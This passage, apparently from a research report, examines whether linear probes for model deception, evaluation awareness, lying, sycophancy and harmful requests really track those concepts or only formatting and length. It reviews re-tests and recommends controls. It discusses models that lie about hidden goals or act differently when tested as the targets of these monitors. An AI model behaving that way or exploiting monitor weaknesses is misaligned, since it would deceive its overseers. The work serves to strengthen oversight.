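| Evaluation awareness, from yes-or-no answers | Nayan and colleagues | Same crossed prompts | Formatting | Mostly held at the best layers |
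| Deception in role-play | Follow-up of September 2026 | Answers in a fixed sentence | Formatting and content | Depended on pooling |
| Lying, from residual rank | Nyoma (own) | Padding to equal length | Formatting | Held, but the control was weak |
| Hallucination | Rathmayr and colleagues (own) | Comparison at similar lengths | Formatting | Held |
| Persona scenario | Li and colleagues (own) | Length alone | Formatting | Beat length in one of four families |
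| Unsafe responses | Li and colleagues (own) | Fixed numbering, grouped requests | Formatting and repetition | New probes did well |
| Unsound research methods | *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) (own) | Length direction removed | Formatting | Held with a loss |
| Reasoning type | Sahoo and colleagues (own) | Dataset averages removed | Cannot tell | Uninformative |
| Deception and truth, several designs | Von Klinski and colleagues | Truth set against three confounds | Meaning | Each failed at least once |
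| Deception, from instruction pairs | *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research* | Harmless falsehoods | Meaning | Often failed |
| Truth, from honest conversations | Jayabahu (own) | Truth set against the required answer | Meaning | Failed in the trained liar |
| Harmful requests | *False Sense of Security* | Word counts, new data | Wording | Failed |
| Harmful requests | Tsatsos (own) | Alarming words in both classes | Wording | Held on XSTest, less on OR-Bench |
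| Harmful requests | Schwarz | Matched topics | Meaning | Large loss, still above text |
| Sycophancy | Baez and colleagues (own) | Word counts | Wording | Small lead over text |
| Unsafe requests about images | Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (own) | Scene and request crossed | Meaning | Held |

The probes in *Trust, but Don't Verify* detect whether a source's methods are specious. Length alone predicted this with an average AUROC of 0.81 within subject areas, but the AUROC was 0.49 in one area and 0.94 in another because the templates differed in length. Removing the direction that predicts length lowered the probes' AUROC across areas from 0.92 to 0.79, so the probes probably relied partly on length.

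### Why these results do not give a rate

The failure rate in the table would be a misleading estimate of the share of published probes affected, because researchers tend to re-test probes that look suspicious, such as those whose two classes have visibly different layouts. Suppose that 20 of 100 published probes depend on formatting, and that researchers re-test 15 probes, 12 of which are affected. If they publish all 12 failures but only one of the three passes, 92% of the published re-tests (12 of 13) will be failures, even though only 20% of the probes are affected.

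Tests by a probe's own developers probably err the other way, in the probe's favour, because the developers can choose the control and have a reason to prefer one that their probe passes. Most of the table's favourable results on formatting come from such tests. The rows are also not independent, because several studies re-tested the same instruction-pair probe.

Null results can go unpublished at two stages. A researcher who finds no usable direction may not publish the result, although *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) is an exception. Someone who re-tests a published probe and finds nothing wrong may also have little to publish.

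Small re-tests add a further problem. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of test texts needed to tell a real signal from chance:

n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 × (AUROC − 0.5)²)

The two *z* values set the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, detecting a true AUROC of 0.60 takes about 206 texts, and detecting 0.55 takes about 824. A weak but real probe could easily appear to have fallen to chance in a re-test with 50 crossed prompts. The paper recommends reporting such a result as underpowered instead of as a failure.

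Outsiders can't re-test many probes because papers often omit the lengths of the texts in each class, the exact chat template or the token that the probe read. Even a probe's makers may lack the details needed. Li and colleagues could not recover the exact mix of training data behind their older probes.

The rate may also be changing, because some newer studies build controls into their data. Donnelly and colleagues trained six of their ten evaluation-awareness probes on sentences in which a model mentions being tested, with other sentences of matching length and format as negatives. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests deception probes on data where the transcript alone can't reveal the label. In one test, the researchers keep only questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then use a hint to push it to a different answer. They discard responses that mention the hint's answer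 key. A text classifier should perform at chance on this data. According to the paper's full title, probes "catch unverbalized deception".

A random sample of published probes would avoid most of these biases if the data and code were available for nearly all of them. The sample would not have to be large. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen probes failed the same formatting control, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 11% to 33%.

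## Which controls expose which artifact

An audit of published probes would need several controls, because each detects some artifacts and misses others. Some controls need only the dataset's text, others reuse saved activations, and the most informative usually need new prompts.

### Shuffled labels

The best-known control comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were concerned that a flexible probe might memorize which label goes with which word instead of finding the label in the activations. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict it. They then calculated

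selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

On activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe could learn almost any assignment of labels to words.

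*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label.

Many studies use a simpler version, which shuffles the labels among the training texts. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still beats chance on the test set, the setup has a flaw, such as copies of the same text in the training and test sets.

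Comparing a probe with a control probe trained on shuffled labels cannot detect a formatting artifact, because shuffling also breaks the link between label and format. In the first section's invented example, 95% of test prompts and 5% of deployment prompts are multiple choice. After shuffling, about half the prompts in each layout have the label "test", so layout no longer predicts the label and the control probe scores about 50%. The original probe responds only to layout and scores 95%. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is about 45 points. A probe that detected testing with 95% accuracy would have the same selectivity.

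Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that their probes scored only about 50% when the labels were shuffled. They took this as evidence that the link between activations and labels was meaningful rather than superficial, but the drop shows only that there was some link. They also wrote each positive and negative pair from the same sentence template, which is better evidence against a layout artifact.

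Shuffling labels only among texts with the same format fixes the control. In the invented example, 950 of the 1,000 multiple-choice prompts would still have the label "test", though not the same 950. A control probe could again score 95% by using layout, which would make the selectivity zero.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Their probes predicted whether the answer would be correct. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could have relied on position. To control for this, they shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The control probes had average AUROCs of 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared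 with 0.84 and 0.80 for the real probes, so position explains little of the result. This does not control for properties that vary within a position, such as whether the token is a digit or a line break.

### Surface baselines

A surface baseline is a classifier trained on the text alone, using the same split as the probe. Its inputs can start with token counts, line breaks and answer options, and word counts can be added next. A high score shows that a probe on this dataset is exposed, in the previous section's terms, but not that it is affected. A low score is reassuring only if the baseline is strong.

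*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows how much a weak baseline can miss. Earlier researchers had found directions in 25 language models that separated descriptions of pain from similar sentences, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on the main dataset. Reviewers tried keyword baselines, which reached at most 0.73, and concluded that the separation was not lexical. Barenholtz instead used static word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. Averaging these vectors over each sentence, without a language model, gave AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88.

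Removing obvious words from the dataset is also a weak control. Barenholtz applied the same method to stories written by a language model that was told never to name the character's emotion. The static vectors still distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. In a separate set of online comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUROC by only about 0.01.

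Static word vectors capture vocabulary well but formatting poorly. Barenholtz's procedure keeps only words and numbers, which removes all formatting, and then averages the vectors, which discards word order. A baseline for a safety probe should therefore combine word vectors with explicit counts of punctuation, line breaks and template markers.

A ceiling like Garg's also helps compare a probe with a baseline. Merzouk and colleagues' response-length probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over guessing the median, while their text baseline achieved 34%.

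### Probing the input embedding

The input embedding consists of the tokens' starting vectors. A probe that already succeeds there doesn't need anything the model computes.

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes on Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model, to tell positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates. The probes used activations averaged over the prompt. The 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts shared no adjectives. Accuracy was 1.000 at the input embedding and stayed at that level through almost all the layers. Holding out adjectives did not prevent this, because words with similar uses, such as "glorious" and "wonderful", have similar input embeddings.

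The sentiment probe also passed the shuffled-label test, with a selectivity of up to 0.73. If accuracy at that layer was 1.000, the control probe scored 0.27, well below chance. This can happen when a single shuffle gives the negative label to slightly more than half of the positive adjectives, so that the control probe learns sentiment in reverse. Averaging over many shuffles would give a more reliable figure.

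Leung then changed the task so that no single word revealed the label. The new label was the sentiment of the whole phrase, so "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Each kind of adjective, and the word "not", appeared equally often in both classes, and a linear classifier using word counts scored at chance. The probe's accuracy was 0.500 at the input embedding, 0.73 at layer 4 and 1.000 by layer 8. On this task, the model had to combine the words before a linear probe could read the label. Leung notes that these accuracies show where the label becomes readable, but not which parts of the model compute it.

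For a safety probe, training a probe on the input embedding shows how well vocabulary, punctuation and template tokens separate the classes on their own. This check should average the embeddings over all tokens, even if the safety probe uses only the last one. When Abdelwahab and colleagues probed Llama-3-8B's input embedding for ambition, accuracy was close to 50% with the last token but 87% with the average over all tokens.

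Probing the input embeddings misses artifacts that arise inside the model. Most current models have no position information in their input embeddings, and massive activations appear only after the first few layers. A probe could therefore perform at chance on the input embeddings and succeed in later layers by using length. Accuracy that rises across layers doesn't rule out a surface cue either, because surface cues can become easier to read in later layers.

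*Excess Separability* (2026) simulates this problem for a test of whether a model has seen benchmark questions during training. The test looks for a signal that grows with depth. It gave false alarms 28% of the time when the simulated surface differences became 25% easier to read over the layers, and 72% of the time when they became 50% easier. As a baseline, the paper uses the signal's curve across layers for two groups that are both known to be negative. For a harmfulness probe, these could be harmless prompts in two formats.

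### Comparing texts of equal length

Researchers can match lengths before training by selecting texts so that both classes have the same length distribution. Alternatively, they can keep the existing probe and compute its AUROC within groups of texts of similar length, as Rathmayr and colleagues did for hallucinations. The second method needs no new activations and tests the original probe.

Texts should be matched by length in tokens, because position is measured in tokens. Devbunova matched them by number of characters, but a line of mathematics can have more tokens than a sentence with the same number of characters. Padding short texts with filler, as in Nyoma's test, equalizes the token counts but adds tokens unlike those in the longer texts.

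Equal lengths do not remove other differences in format. Devbunova's standard evaluation-awareness probe still followed layout after the matching.

Matching on length can create a new shortcut if the concept affects length. Suppose that half the answers in a dataset are deceptive, half are about technical subjects, and the two properties are independent. An answer is long if it is deceptive or technical, and short otherwise. Among the long answers, every honest one is technical, but only half of the deceptive ones are. A detector that flags nontechnical answers as deceptive therefore has an AUROC of 0.75 on the long answers, although subject did not predict deception in the full dataset.

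### Residualizing

Residualizing means using regression to estimate how a nuisance such as length changes the activations, then subtracting the estimated effect. The researcher should fit the regression on the training texts only, then apply it to both the training and test texts. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) does this to remove differences between scanning sessions from brain recordings, and *Family lexicon* uses it to remove the effect of name length from brain data on people and places.

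The first condition is that the nuisance varies within each class. Take the model from the first section, h = t·u + n·v + noise, where 95% of positive texts and 5% of negative texts have the layout. If the regression includes only the layout *n*, its slope is v + 0.9u, because layout and concept usually occur together. After subtraction, the difference between the class averages is

u − 0.9 × 0.9u = 0.19u

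The correction has removed the layout effect, but also 81% of the concept's effect on the averages.

Including the label in the regression avoids this. The slope for *n* is then *v* alone, which the regression estimates by comparing texts of the same class with different layouts. The researcher subtracts only *n*·*v*, which requires no labels for the test texts and leaves *u* as the difference between the classes. But with 1,000 texts per class, only 50 in each class break the pattern, so the estimate of *v* may be noisy. If no texts do, as with the reasoning-type datasets, the regression can't separate *u* from *v*.

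The second condition is that the nuisance has a nearly linear effect, or that the regression models the effect's true shape. In the earlier massive-activation example, the first token contributed 100, 40, 20 and 10 to the averages of texts with 20, 50, 100 and 200 tokens. A straight line fitted to these values leaves residuals of about 27, −20, −19 and 12, so the shortest text still stands out. Regressing on 1/*T* instead of the length *T* removes the effect completely.

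Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confound-leakage* that residualizing can also add information about the nuisance. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a likely case: removing sex, age and education from the data improved predictions of test scores. This can also happen with sparse-autoencoder latents. If a latent is zero on most texts and the regression subtracts a small amount per token, the new value on those texts depends only on length. A nonlinear probe can then use that value to identify those texts by length.

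A simple check is to train a new probe to predict the nuisance from the adjusted activations. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* does this systematically for brain scans. It uses the scans to predict drinking, and separately to predict sex and recruitment site. It also predicts drinking from sex and site alone, and repeats all these predictions after each correction.

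### When the nuisance is a consequence of the concept

Length can be a consequence of lying and not just a quirk of the dataset (see the section on text length). When it is, subtracting length also removes some of the evidence for lying, so a low adjusted score would not show that the original probe was useless for finding lies.

Barenholtz's work on locations includes a clear case of overcorrection. A probe on Llama-2-7B predicted the coordinates of places from their names with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.88. Removing everything a linear regression could predict from a place's country lowered R² to at most 0.01. But a place's country largely determines its approximate location, so the correction removed much of the target along with the nuisance. A new probe could still partly order the places within each country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

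Regressing out length removes its effect whether the length difference is a consequence of the concept or a quirk of the dataset. If the difference arises in the model's own answers to identical prompts, the researcher should report both the original and the adjusted score.

### Crossed designs

A crossed design includes every combination of concept and format, as Devbunova's four groups do. Testing an existing probe on the crossed texts shows what it responds to. Adding them to the training data can produce a better probe, but that probe, like Devbunova's repaired probe, needs a new test on other sources.

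Two differences in average score are more informative than one AUROC for the whole design. The first is between positive and negative texts with the same format, and the second is between formats within the same class. The second can be large even when the AUROC is perfect, as in Klein's example.

*Telling FIBS* applies this design to its training data for deception probes. In one part of the data, the assistant first gives either an honest or a deceptive answer. The user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the assistant replies yes or no. Because the data includes all four combinations, a probe must use both the first answer and the yes or no to determine whether the final reply is a lie, as in Leung's negation task.

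The researchers also score many transcripts twice, once with "Yes" as the final reply and once with "No", and use the difference between the scores. This removes any effect of the preceding conversation's length or layout that is the same for both replies, but not effects that differ between them.

In their strictest comparison, two models give the same denial of a particular hidden goal, which is true for one and a lie for the other. Without the reasoning, the transcripts have the same structure, and the probe still has an AUROC of 0.995. Formatting can't explain this, but differences between the two models' weights might. The probes also distinguish transcripts about a model's true goal from transcripts about other goals, with AUROCs of up to 0.997, which makes the difference in weights a less likely explanation.

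### Holding out whole formats or sources

One control is to train the probe on some formats or datasets and test it on others that contributed no training texts. This needs no artificial prompts, but each source must contain both classes. It works well for detecting probes that have memorized the style of particular collections.

A low score on a held-out source may only mean that the source is harder, so it helps to run the surface baseline on the same source. When Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, the coordinate probes failed on both language models and word vectors, with R² below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average. When he held out whole periods of history, year-of-death predictions reached an R² of 0.19 with Llama-2-7B, but −0.11 and −0.16 with two kinds of word vector. This suggests that the language model contained something the word vectors lacked, even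 though its score was low.

A high transfer score can mislead if the sources share an artifact. If harmful requests are shorter than harmless ones in every source, a probe that uses length will transfer well between them.

### Sweeping token positions and pooling rules

The researcher can also train separate probes for several token positions and pooling rules. Large differences between the probes, like those in the sandbagging and persona tests, show that the result depends on the choice of token, but not which choice is right.

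The most useful token to include in a position sweep is one before the two classes begin to differ, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. If everything up to and including that token is the same in both classes, its activation is the same too, and the AUROC should be exactly 0.5. A higher value indicates a template error, a difference in earlier text or a numerical problem like the padding effect in Qwen3-VL. A sweep can still miss an artifact that affects every token it covers, such as a system prompt that differs between the classes.

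Reporting only the best result of a sweep inflates the score. Testing five token positions at every layer of a 32-layer model gives 160 probes. If these probes were independent and no better than chance, the best would typically have an AUROC of about 0.61 with 100 test texts per class. The inflation is smaller in practice because probes at neighbouring layers give similar scores, but the researcher should still choose the position and layer on data separate from the test set.

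### Intervening on the direction

In an intervention, the researcher adds the probe's direction to the model's activations, or removes it, and measures how the output changes. The researcher then repeats this with many random directions of the same size, because any sufficiently large change can disrupt a model. This is the only control in this section that tests whether the model uses the direction, though it doesn't show whether the direction represents the concept.

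A probe can track a concept accurately through a direction that the model hardly uses. Intervening on that direction then has little effect, even if the probe has no formatting artifact. The effect can also depend on how much of the direction the researcher removes. When Tiwari and colleagues removed a truth probe's whole direction, 18.1% of the model's answers changed. Removing only the 16 latents most closely aligned with it changed 6.8%, compared with 0.7% for random latents.

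A small effect also doesn't show that the model ignores the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed single probe directions from small networks and then trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were almost always as accurate as the old ones. Information can be stored twice, so that removing one copy breaks the original probe but leaves the model another to use.

Jiang therefore kept removing directions until new probes fell to chance or the experiment reached its limit. On two tasks, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when Jiang removed a single direction. They lost 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases when he removed the whole set, but at most 3.9% when he removed random sets of the same size. The random comparison is essential because on a third task, Jiang had to remove 100 of 128 dimensions, and the networks lost 31% to 64% even when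 he removed random sets of that size.

A large effect can come from formatting. Suppose an "evaluation awareness" direction actually encodes lettered answer options. Adding it could make a model answer harmful requests with a single letter, which an automated judge would count as harmless. The experiment would seem to show that evaluation awareness improves the model's behavior.

In one run of an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing 16 latents that both the probe and the model relied on changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues think the latents carry evidence that a statement is true, but the result would look much the same if the latents only made the word "True" more likely. Asking for the same judgments in different words would help separate these explanations.

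### Choosing controls

The table lists controls that expose the artifacts in this report and checks that can miss them. It omits shuffling labels across the whole dataset because that check can miss all of the artifacts.

| Artifact | Controls that expose it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activations in an average | Plotting activation size by position, leaving out or rescaling the largest tokens | Probing the input embedding |
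| Latent that tracks position | Moving the same text to a later position | New texts with the same layout |
| Text length | Length-only classifier, AUROC among texts of equal length | Matching only the average length |
| Template error in one class | Comparing full token lists, probing a token before the classes differ | New texts from the same files |
| Benchmark layout | Crossing layout with context | Length matching |
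| Source dataset | Every label in several sources, with one source held out | Subtracting dataset averages when each label has its own dataset |
| Instruction in the system prompt | True and false answers after the same prompt, for several kinds of prompt | Text classifier given only the reply |
| Presence of an image | Every request with and without a blank image | Filler text of equal length |
| Number of image tokens | Classifier given only the token count, every picture at two sizes | Changing the pictures but not their sizes |
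| Vocabulary | Static word vectors, averaged input embedding | Keyword counts, removing trigger words |

A paper about a new probe could run and report the controls in this order, starting with the cheapest:

1. State the exact template, the token or pooling rule, and the distribution of token counts in each class.
2. Train surface baselines on length, formatting counts and word vectors, using the probe's own training and test split.
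3. Compare the token lists of the two classes, then probe the averaged input embedding and a token before the classes differ.
4. Using the saved activations, recompute the AUROC among texts of equal length and without the oversized tokens, and shuffle labels within each format.
5. Test the unchanged probe on a source that contributed no training data.
6. Build crossed prompts for the formats that predicted the label in step 2, and report the score for every combination.
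7. If the paper claims that the model uses the direction, intervene on it, compare the effect with at least 20 random directions, and refit the probe afterwards.
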